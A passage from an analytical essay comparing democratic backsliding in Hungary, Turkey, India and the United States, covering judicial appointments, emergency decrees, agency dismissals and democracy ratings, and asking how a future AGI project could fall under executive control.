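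A Budapest think tank, the Fundamental Rights Center, called the observers' report inaccurate and argued that the electoral system favours whichever party is more popular, according to XpatLoop's *OSCE Hungary Report Inaccurate Fundamental Rights Center Finds* (2014). This proved correct in April 2026, when the opposition party Tisza won 141 seats and drove Orbán from office. But the think tank also estimated that the ruling parties would have won 61 percent of the seats under the old rules. This estimate supports the observers' complaint, because 61 percent is a comfortable majority but not enough to change the constitution.

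The observers also found that the vote was efficiently run and offered a real choice. Fidesz gained its advantage during the campaign through biased coverage on three of the five television stations the observers monitored, limits on advertising, and government advertisements that looked almost identical to the party's own.

From 2020, Hungary's government did much of its lawmaking without parliament. On March 11 it declared a "state of danger" over the Covid pandemic, which let it issue decrees that override statutes. Horváth (2026), in *Government by Decree*, checked every government decree from that day to the end of 2024. Of 3,160 decrees, 1,081 used emergency powers, and these overrode parts of more than 200 laws and other rules. Over a hundred of the emergency decrees had no visible connection to the pandemic or to the war in Ukraine.

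In May 2022, the war in Ukraine replaced the pandemic as the legal basis for Hungary's state of danger. Until then, the Basic Law allowed a state of danger for natural disasters and industrial accidents, and the government had spent three months handling the effects of the war under the pandemic emergency. Parliament then added wars in neighbouring countries to the permitted grounds, and the government declared a new emergency the same day. Horváth notes that no other European country except Ukraine declared a constitutional emergency over the war. After another reform that November, the government needed parliament's permission for each extension, and parliament kept granting it for six months at a time.

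The emergency was still in force during the 2026 election campaign. In Telex's *Hungarian parliament extends state of danger until next May* (2025), the co-chair of the Hungarian Helsinki Committee, a human rights group, warned that the government could redraw electoral districts by decree, though he did not expect it to. A reform that took effect in January 2026 was meant to tighten limits on emergency powers by requiring a two-thirds vote to let decrees override laws for a fixed period, according to Hetzmann's *Hungary prepares to implement constitutional amendments limiting emergency powers* (2025). But Fidesz had a two-thirds majority, and the Hungarian Helsinki Committee (2026) said that the government still had "an excessive, carte blanche mandate".

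On February 3, 2026, Hungary's government ended by decree pending lawsuits over a tax that took money from richer municipalities, including opposition-run Budapest. Human Rights Watch's *Hungary* (2026) called this a severe blow to the rule of law. JURIST's *HRW criticizes Hungary termination of court cases on municipal tax* reports that the courts had repeatedly insisted on their right to hear such cases, and that the country's highest ordinary court had upheld one of those rulings in November. Sixteen years after Fidesz's victory, some judges were still willing to rule against the government, but it could take the cases away from them.

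### Turkey, 2010 to 2025

Erdoğan's party, the AKP, had governed for almost eight years before it changed how Turkey chose its senior judges. It had reason to distrust the judges, since the Constitutional Court had come within one vote of banning the party in 2008. The army had forced out four governments since 1960, and the constitution dated from 1982, when generals ruled the country.

On September 12, 2010, Turkish voters approved a package of constitutional amendments with 58 percent of the vote. The package enlarged the Constitutional Court from 11 regular members to 17 and the council that appoints and disciplines judges from 7 to 22. Ordinary judges and prosecutors would elect many of the council's new members, which looked more democratic than letting the top courts choose them. The European Commission welcomed the package, and some Turkish liberals campaigned for it under the slogan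 "not enough, but yes". The reform also let allies of the government win control of the council within weeks. In 2010, it was hard to tell whether the reform was an attempt to expand the government's power or an overdue correction, and it was probably some of both.

Many of those allies were followers of the preacher Fethullah Gülen, who later became Erdoğan's enemy. In December 2013 prosecutors opened a corruption investigation that reached ministers' families. The government blamed Gülen's followers and in February 2014 passed a law giving the justice minister much more power over the council. The Constitutional Court annulled parts of the law in April, but its ruling did not undo the staff changes the minister had already made.

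On the night of July 15, 2016, part of the army tried to overthrow Erdoğan, and about 250 people died resisting it. The next day the judicial council suspended more than 2,700 judges and prosecutors. It could hardly have investigated so many people overnight, which suggests somebody had prepared the lists earlier. The government declared a state of emergency on July 20 and extended it seven times, until July 2018. Its emergency decrees dismissed about 125,000 public employees by name, including teachers, police officers and academics.

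In the early 1990s, Turkey's Constitutional Court reviewed emergency decrees to determine whether they really dealt with the emergency. In October 2016, it reversed itself and said that the constitution gave it no power to review them. By then, two of its members were in jail, and their colleagues had voted to remove them from the court.

Erdoğan then held a second referendum, on April 16, 2017, while the emergency was in force. Officially, 51.4 percent voted in favour. The amendments abolished the office of prime minister and let the president appoint ministers and senior officials without parliament's approval. They also cut the judicial council to 13 members. The president chose four, parliament chose seven, and the justice minister and a deputy held the other two seats, so ordinary judges no longer elected any members. The Venice Commission, which advises European governments on constitutional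 law, called the plan a "dangerous step backwards".

The later case of Ekrem İmamoğlu shows that a leader may need little new law once the earlier changes are in place. İmamoğlu, from the main opposition party, won the Istanbul mayoralty in March 2019. The electoral board annulled the result, and he won the rerun by a much larger margin. On March 18, 2025, days before his party was due to choose him as its presidential candidate, Istanbul University cancelled his degree. Turkish presidents must have a university degree. Police detained him the next morning, and on March 23 a court jailed him pending trial for corruption. He denies the charges. In November prosecutors filed an indictment of almost 4,000 pages, seeking a sentence of more than 2,000 years.

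A university, the police and the courts all acted against the mayor of Istanbul, Erdoğan's strongest rival, within a week. By then, few judges could have stopped them without risking their own careers. The corruption charges against the mayor might still be true, even though they help Erdoğan.

### India since 2014

Modi has never had Orbán's freedom to rewrite the constitution. An amendment needs a two-thirds vote in each house of parliament, and changes to the higher courts also need the agreement of half the states. Since 1973 the Supreme Court has claimed the power to strike down even a properly passed amendment if it damages the constitution's "basic structure".

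In India, senior judges choose new judges. In August 2014, soon after Narendra Modi took office, parliament voted to give this power to a commission that included the law minister. The opposition largely supported the change because the old system was secretive and had many critics. The Supreme Court struck down the commission in October 2015 by four votes to one. So the first check the new government tried to change survived, although ministers could still delay appointments by not responding to the judges' recommendations.

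Most of what followed happened under ordinary laws. Nord and colleagues describe the government and Modi's party, the BJP, slowly and systematically harassing critical journalists and attacking civil society groups and the opposition. In June 2017, federal investigators searched the homes of the founders of NDTV, a news channel that often criticised the government. In February 2023, tax officials spent three days in the BBC's Indian offices, weeks after it broadcast a documentary about Modi's role during deadly riots in 2002. That October, police arrested the founder of the news site NewsClick under an anti-terrorism law. The Supreme Court ruled his arrest invalid in May 2024, after he had spent seven months in jail.

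In 2017 the government also introduced electoral bonds, which let companies and individuals donate unlimited sums to parties without the public learning who had paid. It put the scheme in a finance bill, which the upper house could not block. The BJP received about half of the money. In February 2024 the Supreme Court unanimously struck down the scheme and made the state bank publish the donors' names. By then the bonds had been in use for six years, including during one general election.

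At about the same time, in February 2024, tax authorities froze accounts of Congress, the largest opposition party, over an old tax return. Congress said it could not pay for its campaign. The tax department later told the Supreme Court that it would not try to collect the rest of its claim until after the election. In March, the Enforcement Directorate, an agency that investigates money laundering, arrested Arvind Kejriwal, the chief minister of Delhi and leader of another opposition party. The Supreme Court released him for part of the campaign.

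The government also secured its influence over the Election Commission. In March 2023 the Supreme Court ruled that a panel including the chief justice should choose the commissioners until parliament passed a law on appointments. In December parliament passed a law that replaced the chief justice with a minister selected by the prime minister. The prime minister and his minister can now outvote the panel's only other member, the leader of the opposition.

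Indian officials reject the ratings. In 2021 the foreign minister, S. Jaishankar, called the organisations behind them "self-appointed custodians of the world". Sanjeev Sanyal and Aakanksha Arora of the prime minister's economic advisory council argued in 2022 that such indices depend on the opinions of a few unnamed experts. They also objected that some indices rated India about the same as during the 1970s Emergency, when Indira Gandhi jailed her opponents and postponed elections.

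The 2024 election gave critics of the ratings more evidence. The BJP fell from 303 of 543 seats to 240, and Modi needed smaller parties to stay in office. Voters in an autocracy rarely do this to the ruling party. But V-Dem also considers the freedoms surrounding elections, and its 2025 data do not place India among the countries whose label is uncertain. The arrests, tax cases and new laws are on the public record, so they can be assessed without relying on expert surveys. They are good evidence that India's democracy has weakened, but weaker evidence that India is no longer a democracy.

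### What Pegasus proved, and what it did not

Pegasus is spyware made by the Israeli company NSO Group, which says it sells only to governments. It can read a phone's messages and switch on its microphone without the owner noticing. In July 2021 the journalism network Forbidden Stories and Amnesty International published findings from a leaked list of about 50,000 phone numbers that they believed NSO's customers had selected. A number's presence on the list does not prove that anyone hacked the phone. Amnesty's technicians had to examine the phone to establish that.

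The list had about 300 Hungarian numbers, and Amnesty found traces of Pegasus on the phones of journalists, including two who worked for the investigative site Direkt36. In November 2021 Lajos Kósa, a senior Fidesz politician, admitted that the interior ministry had bought the software but said that every use was lawful. Hungary's data protection authority reported in January 2022 that it had found no illegal use in the cases it examined.

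This finding may well be correct, because the law allowed so much surveillance. A 1995 statute, passed long before Orbán returned to power, let the justice minister approve secret surveillance for national security without asking a judge. His government extended this procedure to a new anti-terrorism police force in 2011. In 2016 the European Court of Human Rights ruled that the safeguards were inadequate, but Hungary left ministers in charge of approvals. Orbán's government also bought a much more powerful surveillance tool to use under this procedure. Nobody has publicly proved who requested the surveillance of each journalist, or whether the results reached the prime minister's office.

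The Indian case is less certain. About 300 of the verified numbers were Indian, including one that the opposition leader Rahul Gandhi had used, and Amnesty found traces of Pegasus on the phones of several journalists and an opposition strategist. The New York Times reported in 2022 that India had bought Pegasus in 2017 in a larger arms deal with Israel. The government has neither confirmed nor denied the purchase.

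The Supreme Court refused to accept "national security" as a complete answer and appointed a technical committee in October 2021. The committee found malicious software on five of the 29 phones it examined, without conclusive proof that it was Pegasus, and said that the government had not cooperated. So there is good forensic evidence that somebody used Pegasus against Indian critics of the government, and strong circumstantial evidence about who it was, but no official finding. As in Hungary, the rules on interception were in place before the leader took office. Under laws from 1885 and 2000, a senior official in the home ministry can approve interception without a judge seeing the request.

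Surveillance by an AGI would be harder to detect. Outsiders could test for Pegasus because the spyware left traces on the victim's own phone. If a government used an AGI to analyse data it already held, its targets might have nothing to examine.

### Investigators, tax files and emergency law

India's investigating agencies are the clearest example of power that a leader inherited. The Central Bureau of Investigation is older than the BJP. In May 2013, before Modi took office, the Supreme Court called it a "caged parrot" that spoke in its master's voice; Congress was then in government. The Enforcement Directorate dates from the 1950s and gets its main powers from a 2002 money-laundering act, which makes bail very hard to get. A BJP-led government passed the act, and a Congress-led government brought it into force in 2005.

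The Indian Express found that 60 percent of the prominent politicians whom the Bureau investigated under the Congress-led government of 2004 to 2014 belonged to the opposition. Between 2014 and 2022, the share was 95 percent. At the Enforcement Directorate, it rose from 54 to 95 percent. The suspects may have been guilty, but the concern is selective enforcement. In 2024, the newspaper identified 25 opposition politicians who had faced corruption investigations and then joined the BJP or its allies. In 23 of those cases, the investigation closed or stalled.

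Modi's government inherited an agency under a ministry, with wide powers of arrest and little protection from political instructions. Congress had used the agency in moderation, perhaps from principle or perhaps because its coalition partners would have objected, but that restraint did not bind the next government. Modi's government later amended the money-laundering act in the agency's favour.

Kovács and Tóth note that, well before 2010, Hungarian prosecutors had to obey their superiors and the justice minister had no authority over them. A government that placed an ally at the top could therefore expect loyalty throughout the prosecution service without giving public orders. Péter Polt, whom Fidesz elected chief prosecutor in 2010, held the post until 2025 and then became president of the Constitutional Court. Critics complained more about corruption cases that prosecutors never pursued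 than about prosecutions of the opposition. A backsliding leader who controlled an AGI could likewise benefit by telling it not to look for certain wrongdoing.

Before the 2022 election, Telex reports, the Hungarian government issued an emergency decree that lifted the confidentiality of tax information so that the prime minister could send letters to voters. Every modern state collects such information. Hungary's had not been gathered for campaigning, and the confidentiality rule had prevented that use.

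The generals who wrote Turkey's 1982 constitution gave the cabinet power to rule by decree in an emergency and barred ordinary challenges to those decrees in the Constitutional Court. Governments used emergency rule in the mostly Kurdish southeast from 1987, and the last of it ended in November 2002, within two weeks of the AKP taking office. The party presented this as proof of its democratic intentions, but it left the constitutional provisions in place and used them across the whole country in 2016.

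The AKP also built on what it had inherited. A September 2016 decree let the interior ministry replace elected mayors accused of terrorism with its own appointees, and the ministry soon took over most of the towns run by the main Kurdish party. When the state of emergency ended in July 2018, parliament wrote several emergency powers into ordinary law for three years, including the power to dismiss public employees for alleged links to terrorism. It later extended some of these powers.

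In Hungary, even a reformer with no plan to entrench himself has found some of Viktor Orbán's powers convenient. In 2016 Orbán's government introduced a "state of crisis caused by mass migration", which allows police to push asylum seekers back across the border without hearing their cases. His successor, Péter Magyar, campaigned on restoring the rule of law, but in September 2026 he extended the measure until the end of the year, according to Human Rights Watch's *Hungary extends abusive migration state of emergency* (2026), which says that the conditions for it no longer exist. Magyar said he needed time to agree on new border rules with the European Union. Daily News Hungary's *Hungary 6 year state of emergency ends* adds that he had also asked the outgoing government to prolong the wartime emergency for a few weeks, and that parliament instead turned decrees into permanent law. Many of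 these were harmless, such as debt relief for farmers hit by frost.

### What the three cases share, and where they differ

All three leaders tried to gain influence over the choice of judges before they relied heavily on police and prosecutors. Orbán did so within weeks of coming to power, Erdoğan after almost eight years, and Modi within three months, though his attempt failed. This order makes sense because a prosecutor who files a weak case against an opponent needs a judge who will at least be slow to dismiss it. The three leaders kept the courts but changed who sat on them or what they could hear, or acted faster than the judges could respond.

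Orbán, Erdoğan and Modi used very different means. Orbán used a parliamentary supermajority, and the old constitutional order was gone within three years, according to Social Europe's *Orbán Is Gone, but His State Machine Remains* (2026). Erdoğan needed two referendums and the real emergency created by a coup attempt between them. Modi has mostly worked through existing agencies and statutes. India's courts have struck down important measures, though often late, while Turkey's courts have become much less willing to do so.

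Repression also differed. Turkey jailed a large number of people, while Halmai says that Hungary did not become a police state. Hungary banned the Budapest Pride march in 2025, but Human Rights Watch's *World Report 2026; Hungary* (2026) describes record crowds marching anyway. Despite its extensive legal power, the government could not or would not make its police stop them. All three leaders also gained influence over private media and business, which matters for the comparison with a privately owned AGI.

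On premise 1, the record shows clearly that where an institution took orders from the executive, as the Enforcement Directorate and the Hungarian interior ministry did, the new leader could use it without changing the constitution. Where somebody else chose an institution's members, the leader first had to change the appointment rules, which took anywhere from a few weeks to many years and has not fully worked with India's Supreme Court. These cases show that a leader who wants to abuse power can usually start with existing institutions. They can't show how often new leaders do so, because these countries are well known for the very reason that their democracies declined.

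A new leader could have used an AGI project under an Indian-style ministry from the first day in office. A Hungarian project with a board that only a two-thirds majority in parliament could replace would have looked much safer in 2009, but Orbán would have controlled it by the summer of 2010.

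## How far has presidential power grown in the United States?

Since returning to office in January 2025, President Trump has gained a great deal of power without amending the US Constitution. Orbán, by contrast, had to change Hungary's constitution before he could choose its judges alone. Trump fired officials whom statutes protected from removal and withheld money that Congress had appropriated. He then defended these actions in court, winning several of the most important cases and losing others. In November 2026, his party lost both houses of Congress.

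### The power to dismiss

On January 24, 2025, four days after taking office, Trump fired about 17 inspectors general, the officials who investigate waste and abuse inside federal agencies. The law requires a president to give Congress 30 days' notice and specific reasons, and he gave neither. In September a federal judge, Ana Reyes, ruled that the firings were unlawful but refused to reinstate the inspectors, because Trump could give proper notice and fire them again a month later. Nord and colleagues report that Trump also removed the Senate-confirmed head of the Office of Special Counsel, which protects federal whistleblowers.

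In March 2025 Trump fired both Democratic members of the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces competition and consumer law. The 1914 law that created the commission lets a president remove a member only for inefficiency, neglect of duty or malfeasance. Trump alleged none of these, and the dismissal letters said only that the commissioners' service was "inconsistent with the Administration's priorities" (*Supreme Court Slaughters Humprey’s Executor*, The National Law Review, 2026). One of them, Rebecca Slaughter, sued, and her case reached the Supreme Court.

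Precedent favoured Slaughter. In 1935, in *Humphrey's Executor v. United States*, the U.S. Supreme Court ruled unanimously that President Franklin Roosevelt could not fire an FTC commissioner over policy, and Congress later created many other agencies on the same model. But on June 29, 2026, the Court sided with Trump in *Trump v. Slaughter*. The six-to-three decision explicitly overruled the 1935 case, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Trump v. Slaughter and the Future of For-Cause Removal Protections* (2026). Chief Justice John Roberts kept one part of the old rule, which lets Congress protect the members of an agency that "exercises no part of the executive power".

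Few agencies will qualify, because most regulators do at least one of the things that the Court counted as executive at the FTC. The law firm Faegre Drinker's *Supreme Court Decides Trump v. Slaughter* lists them: writing rules that fill in the details of statutes, deciding cases in-house, and suing on behalf of the United States. NPR's *Supreme Court cements Trump's power over agencies long considered independent* (2026) points out that the ruling also in effect ends the requirement that the FTC include members of both parties, since a president can now fire every commissioner from the other party. The FTC's chairman helps lead Trump's AI task force, so the decision already affects AI policy.

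The same day, the Court protected Lisa Cook, a governor of the Federal Reserve (the central bank). Trump had announced in August 2025 that he was removing her over allegations of mortgage fraud, which she denies. The Congressional Research Service's *Trump v. Cook and For-Cause Removal of Federal Reserve Governors* reports that five justices refused to let him remove her while her lawsuit continued. They held that courts can review such a dismissal, and that Cook had not received the notice and hearing the law requires. Roberts and Brett Kavanaugh joined the three liberal justices. Semafor's *Supreme Court says Trump can’t fire Fed governor* stresses that the ruling is interim and leaves open whether mortgage fraud, if proven, would justify removing her.

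It is hard to find a principle that protects the Federal Reserve but not the FTC. In 2025 the Court's majority called the bank a "uniquely structured, quasi-private entity" in the tradition of the country's first national banks. In a dissent quoted in Axios' *What the Supreme Court has said* (2025), Justice Elena Kagan called this a "puzzle" and wrote that the bank's independence has the same constitutional basis as that of the agencies whose members Trump had fired. Her reasoning is stronger, but the exception for the Fed has survived so far.

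### The democratic argument for presidential control

The *Slaughter* ruling is based on the unitary executive theory. Article II of the Constitution gives "the executive Power" to one person, the president, and the theory holds that everyone who uses that power must answer to the president. Its defenders consider this democratic because voters cannot remove an FTC commissioner but can remove the president responsible for her. Roberts argued that subordinates must be removable if they are to "remain accountable to the President, and the President to the people". Smith (2026), in *Trump v. Slaughter*, a commentary for the conservative Daily Signal, emphasises that the removal power belongs to any president. A Democrat who wins in 2028 could use it to dismiss Trump's appointees.

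The administration makes the same case. In an executive order of February 18, 2025, Trump complained that independent regulators used executive power without enough accountability to the president and, through him, to the American people. He told them to submit their major rules to the White House for review. After *Slaughter*, he wrote that presidents had wanted such a decision since the 1930s, according to Mint's *US Supreme Court backs Trump's firing of FTC Commissioner Rebecca Slaughter*. That is fair, since Franklin Roosevelt, a Democrat, had also tried to fire an FTC commissioner.

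Six of nine justices have now accepted the theory's central claim about dismissals, so Nord and colleagues' description of it as "a fringe constitutional doctrine" no longer fits, if it ever did. A more ambitious version would also let the president decline to carry out statutes that hinder him. Justice Sonia Sotomayor feared in her dissent that the majority had moved toward this version, turning the duty to execute the laws into "a license to act in defiance of those very laws".

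Voters also elected the Congresses that limited the president's power to fire officials, and earlier presidents signed those limits into law. It isn't obvious that officials should answer to voters only through the president. A second-term president will never face the voters again, and voters can judge only what they know about, so inspectors general exist partly to inform them. Even so, the argument for presidential control is reasonable for a consumer regulator. If the regulator does badly, voters can elect a new president, who can choose a new regulator. But this assumes that the next election will be fair, and a leader who has inherited an AGI might use it to make that election less fair.

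### Money, orders and records

The Constitution gives Congress the power to decide what the government spends. Under the Impoundment Control Act of 1974, a president can ask Congress to cancel spending and can withhold the money for 45 days while Congress considers the request. If Congress does not agree, the president must release the money. Trump followed this procedure in 2025, and in July Congress cancelled about $9 billion in funding for foreign aid and public broadcasting.

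A month later he asked Congress to cancel another $4.9 billion in foreign aid. The request came so late in the budget year that the money would expire on September 30, before the 45 days were up, so he could cancel it without a vote. Aid groups sued, and on September 26 the Supreme Court let him withhold about $4 billion while the case continued. The majority thought the 1974 law probably gave private groups no right to enforce it. The law does let Congress's auditor, the Government Accountability Office, sue. The office found several violations in 2025 but did not sue that year.

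In 2025, Trump relied far more on executive orders than on legislation. Nord and colleagues count 225 orders and only 49 new laws, and say almost all of the laws dealt with minor matters. The comparison is rough, because some orders were ceremonial and one of the laws rewrote much of the tax code and cut Medicaid. Still, some orders effectively closed agencies Congress had created, and Congress let this happen. More than 300,000 employees left the federal government that year.

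This way of governing met its clearest defeat over tariffs. Trump had imposed tariffs on most of the world under a 1977 emergency law that never mentions them. On February 20, 2026, in *Learning Resources v. Trump*, the Supreme Court ruled 6–3 that the law did not let him do so. Two justices he had appointed, Neil Gorsuch and Amy Coney Barrett, joined the majority. Trump called the justices "fools" and "lapdogs" and then announced a 10 percent global tariff under a different statute. Nord and colleagues say that he was in effect circumventing the Court. This seems too harsh, because the second statute does allow tariffs, though only for 150 days unless Congress extends them. By switching to it, Trump obeyed the ruling and accepted a time limit he had not faced under the emergency law.

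The administration has also been combining the personal data that federal agencies hold. An executive order of March 20, 2025 directed agencies to open their unclassified records to officials chosen by the president or agency heads, and to remove barriers to sharing records with one another. Its stated purpose was to find waste and fraud, which are real problems. Government auditors estimated about $162 billion in improper payments for 2024. In June the Supreme Court let the Department of Government Efficiency (DOGE), a temporary cost-cutting office, read Social Security records while a lawsuit over its access continued. In August the tax service gave immigration officers about 47,000 of the more than one million taxpayer addresses they had requested. A federal judge halted the arrangement in November.

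States hold some of the most politically useful records. The Justice Department asked nearly every state for its voter registration lists and sued 24 that refused, according to Nord and colleagues. ProPublica's *“Chaos” in the Air* reports that the administration wanted the lists unredacted. The government has made more of the connections that a single file on every American would need, though no public evidence shows that it has built one. A future president would inherit those connections.

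### Hoover, Nixon and the laws that followed

American presidents and police chiefs abused federal agencies long before 2025, even when the country was in no danger of becoming an autocracy. From 1956 to 1971, J. Edgar Hoover's FBI ran a secret programme, COINTELPRO, against people and groups he considered subversive. It began with the Communist Party and spread to civil rights organisations, Black nationalists, opponents of the Vietnam War and the Ku Klux Klan. Agents forged letters to break up marriages and friendships, tried to get people fired, and planted stories in newspapers. In 1964 they sent Martin Luther King Jr. recordings from his hotel rooms with an anonymous letter that he took as urging him to kill himself. A Senate committee under Frank Church later counted more than 2,000 such operations.

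The programme ran under four presidents, two from each party. It ended because burglars broke into an FBI office in Media, Pennsylvania, in March 1971 and mailed the stolen files to newspapers.

Richard Nixon's White House wanted to use the tax service against his political opponents. In 1971 the president's lawyer, John Dean, wrote a memo on how to "use the available federal machinery to screw our political enemies". In September 1972 he gave the head of the tax service, Johnnie Walters, a list of about 490 supporters of Nixon's election opponent and asked him to investigate them. Walters took the list to Treasury Secretary George Shultz, who told him to do nothing. Walters locked it in a safe and later gave it to congressional investigators. Nixon also refused to spend billions of dollars that Congress had approved, and in October 1973 he had the prosecutor investigating the Watergate burglary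 dismissed, after two senior officials resigned rather than dismiss him.

Congress responded with a series of reforms. Trump's second term has put many of them under strain.

| Reform | What it responded to | What happened in 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Impoundment Control Act, 1974 | Nixon's refusal to spend money that Congress had voted | The Supreme Court let Trump withhold about $4 billion |
| Privacy Act, 1974 | Secret government files on citizens | The Court let DOGE read Social Security records during a lawsuit |
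| Tax confidentiality rules, 1976 | White House pressure on the tax service | The service shared addresses with immigration officers until a judge stopped it |
| Ten-year term for the FBI director, 1976 | Hoover's 48 years in charge | Christopher Wray left more than two years early, after Trump named a replacement |
| Inspector General Act, 1978 | Fraud and abuse inside agencies | Trump fired about 17 inspectors without the required notice |
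| Civil Service Reform Act, 1978 | White House schemes to put loyalists in career jobs | Trump fired the special counsel and a member of the board that hears employees' appeals |

Most of these laws gave no one outside the executive branch the power to stop the president directly. They required notice, reasons, reports and fixed terms, and relied on presidents to fear the scandal of ignoring them. That worked tolerably for almost fifty years. But a president who doesn't mind the scandal can ignore much of what these laws require, at least while his party controls Congress.

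It is still encouraging that in the 1970s Congress and the press exposed the abuses, and that Nixon, who had committed some of them, resigned. But Hoover and Nixon both needed other people to carry out their schemes. Hoover's agents left paper files in a lightly guarded office, and Nixon needed Walters to order the investigations.

### The midterms of November 2026

The Trump administration pressured the people who run American elections. In March 2025 Trump ordered that voters show proof of citizenship and restricted voting by mail, but courts blocked much of the order. In January 2026 the FBI searched the election warehouse in Fulton County, Georgia, where Trump had disputed his 2020 defeat. Nissenbaum (2026), in *The Trump administration’s threats to prosecute election officials have stoked fear*, describes federal agents who went to election offices and pressed officials to set ballots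 aside. Shortly before the vote, the administration threatened to prosecute officials who did not reject ballots from people it had identified as likely noncitizens. Courts had thwarted most of the administration's plans by then, according to ProPublica. Ben Hovland, whom Trump had fired from the federal Election Assistance Commission, worried that the noise would persuade people to stay at home.

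Many people voted despite worries that Trump would interfere. Early voting was 34 percent higher than in 2022, and NPR's *Tens of millions cast ballots for midterms despite worries of Trump's interference* (2026) describes Election Day, November 3, as fairly normal. The Justice Department sent monitors to every state. In New Mexico some of them reportedly questioned voters, and the department promised to address the problem. Immigration and FBI agents did not serve as monitors because the department had barred them on October 28, after the civil rights group NAACP went to court, according to Hindustan Times' *ICE and FBI agents stay off polling places for US midterms* (2026). That night Trump told the New York Times that he was "absolutely willing" to accept the results.

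Democrats won 56 of the 100 Senate seats and at least 259 of the 435 House seats, their best House result in a general election since 1990, according to The Korea Times' *Democrats clinch historic House majority of at least 259 seats* (2026). NPR's *Democrats win full control of Congress* (2026) reports that they also won at least three Florida districts that Republicans had redrawn to keep them from winning.

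The close races are perhaps better evidence than the landslide that the ruling party does not control the vote count, because a party that did would not lose seats by a few hundred votes. *US Democrats Prepare to Take Both Chambers* (The Rio Times, 2026) reports that a Republican in North Carolina who had been in Congress since 2005 lost by about 330 votes, that another in Tennessee lost by about 280, and that both conceded.

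Trump was less gracious about Alaska's Senate race. Allies of the Democratic candidate had helped recruit a second candidate with the same name as the Republican incumbent, Dan Sullivan. This was a shabby trick, but Trump responded by ordering the Justice Department to sue to stop the state from certifying a narrow Republican defeat. A federal judge threw the case out days before the election, according to The Daily Beast's *Final Senate Seat Finally Called Two Whole Weeks After Election*, and the department appealed. The Democrat won by about four points.

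The elections held up partly because the Constitution leaves running them mainly to the states, not the president. Thousands of local officials from both parties count the votes, and Trump had no power to replace them, though he could threaten them.

The new Congress meets on January 3, 2027, with the power to issue subpoenas and reject Trump's nominees. About seven in ten voters had said that Congress was not doing enough to check the president, according to the Associated Press' *Voters Give Democrats Control of Congress in Rebuke to Trump* (2026). Congress can block and expose the president's actions much more easily than it can change the law. Trump has promised to become "Mr. Veto", and overriding a veto takes two-thirds of both houses, or 290 representatives and 67 senators if all vote. The Democrats have far fewer. The White House has said that the planned investigations may amount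 to "blatant criminality", and Trump has ordered a Justice Department inquiry into threats to impeach him, according to a headline on CBS News' *2026 midterm election live updates* (2026).

### What the ratings add

Nord and colleagues score the United States at 0.79 on the Liberal Democracy Index in 2023, 0.75 in 2024 and 0.57 in 2025. The 24 percent fall in 2025 was the country's largest in one year since 1789, and it moved the United States from 20th to 51st place out of 179. A fall of that size took over four years in Hungary under Orbán and about a decade in India and Turkey. The US score is now back at its level of 1965, when many Black Americans still could not vote, but today's decline comes mostly from weaker checks on the president and pressure on his critics.

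The component scores show where the experts saw the damage.

| V-Dem component | Before | 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Legislative constraints on the executive | 0.86 (2024) | 0.61 |
| Judicial constraints on the executive | 0.90 (2024) | 0.84 |
| Freedom of expression | 0.94 (2023) | 0.73 |
| Civil rights and equality before the law | 0.94 (2023) | 0.82 |

The steepest fall has been in Congress's constraints on the president. On a scale from 0 to 4, the rating for how readily lawmakers would investigate the executive dropped from 3.7 in 2023 to 2.3. Some of this may reverse quickly, because Republicans controlled Congress in 2025 and Democrats are eager to investigate. But earlier presidents also had friendly Congresses, and V-Dem's score for legislative constraints had not been this low for over a century.

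V-Dem updates its election ratings only in election years, so its 2025 scores still reflect the 2024 vote, which its experts considered free and fair. Because elections make up a large part of the index, this limited how far the American score could fall. A bad midterm in 2026 could have lowered it much further. The midterm that took place gives the experts little reason to lower the score that much when they rate 2026, though they may mark the country down for the threats against officials.

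Two other ratings also fell, by different amounts. Bright Line Watch, a group of political scientists, regularly asks colleagues at American universities to rate the country's democracy from 0 to 100. The average rating fell from 67 just after the November 2024 election to 55 in February 2025. The score from Freedom House, a Washington organisation that rates political rights and civil liberties, fell much less, from 84 out of 100 for 2024 to 81 for 2025. Freedom House still rates the country as free. Its score is based on 25 questions worth up to four points each, so it changes slowly. The United States scored 94 for 2010, so the decline began well before 2025.

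The agreement between V-Dem and Bright Line Watch is weaker evidence than it looks, because both survey academics, some of whom may well have answered both surveys. The administration has also cut universities' funding and put pressure on their teaching. Professors have reason to be alarmed by this, and their alarm may affect how they score everything else.

Andrew Little and Anne Meng raised a broader version of this problem in *Measuring Democratic Backsliding* (2024). They compared expert ratings with things researchers can count, such as how often ruling parties lose elections, whether leaders evade term limits, and how many journalists governments jail or kill. The expert ratings showed democracy declining around the world over the previous decade, but the counts showed little change. Little and Meng suggested that experts might have become more pessimistic, perhaps from reading so much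 about backsliding, and might now give worse scores for the same conduct. They did not deny that particular countries had declined. They also acknowledged that leaders might have found subtler methods that the counts miss, but if so, those methods were not helping them win many more elections.

Carl Henrik Knutsen and colleagues at V-Dem replied that counting also requires judgment, because somebody has to choose what to count and how each number relates to democracy. They found little sign that their experts had become harsher over time. Another political scientist, Michael Miller, argued that the counts are especially poor at measuring change within democracies. Both replies have merit. A government can spend years bringing the courts and the press under its control between elections, and a count of election defeats will not show any change during that time.

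Four of V-Dem's five principal investigators wrote a commentary in its 2026 report in which they complain of "inflated language" and too little attention to uncertainty. They note that scores for 175 of 179 countries did not change significantly between 2024 and 2025. But they do not dispute the American decline, which they call "the big story" of the year, so the disagreement over global averages gives little reason to doubt it.

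By Little and Meng's standard, the 2026 midterms are good news, since the ruling party lost heavily and accepted most of its defeats. But counting election defeats would miss nearly everything in the first half of this account, such as the fired inspectors general and the unspent appropriations. As in India, the public record is enough without the ratings, and it shows a president with more control of the executive branch than the office had in 2024. The record is much weaker support for Steven Levitsky's view, which Nord and colleagues cite, that the United States already has some type of authoritarian government. That view was hard to reconcile with the way the country voted in November.

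### A federal AGI project after *Slaughter*

Suppose Congress had created a federal AGI commission in 2024, with five members from both parties who served seven-year terms and could be fired only for misconduct. This was the standard American way to make an agency partly independent of the White House. After *Slaughter*, a president could probably fire all five members on the first day and, with the Senate's approval, replace them with people who would follow orders.

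The commission's lawyers could argue that research is not executive power. That might work for a laboratory that only published papers, but it would be very hard to maintain once the AGI helped to collect taxes, catch criminals or plan military operations, or once the commission made binding rules about who could use it. The lawyers could also ask for the Federal Reserve's exception. Roberts accepted that "not all offices created by Congress necessarily come with executive power", as NPR quotes him, but his examples were the federal courts and the central bank, and AGI has no eighteenth-century precedent. The exception also gives limited protection, because Trump could still accuse Cook of fraud, and she kept her job by a single vote.

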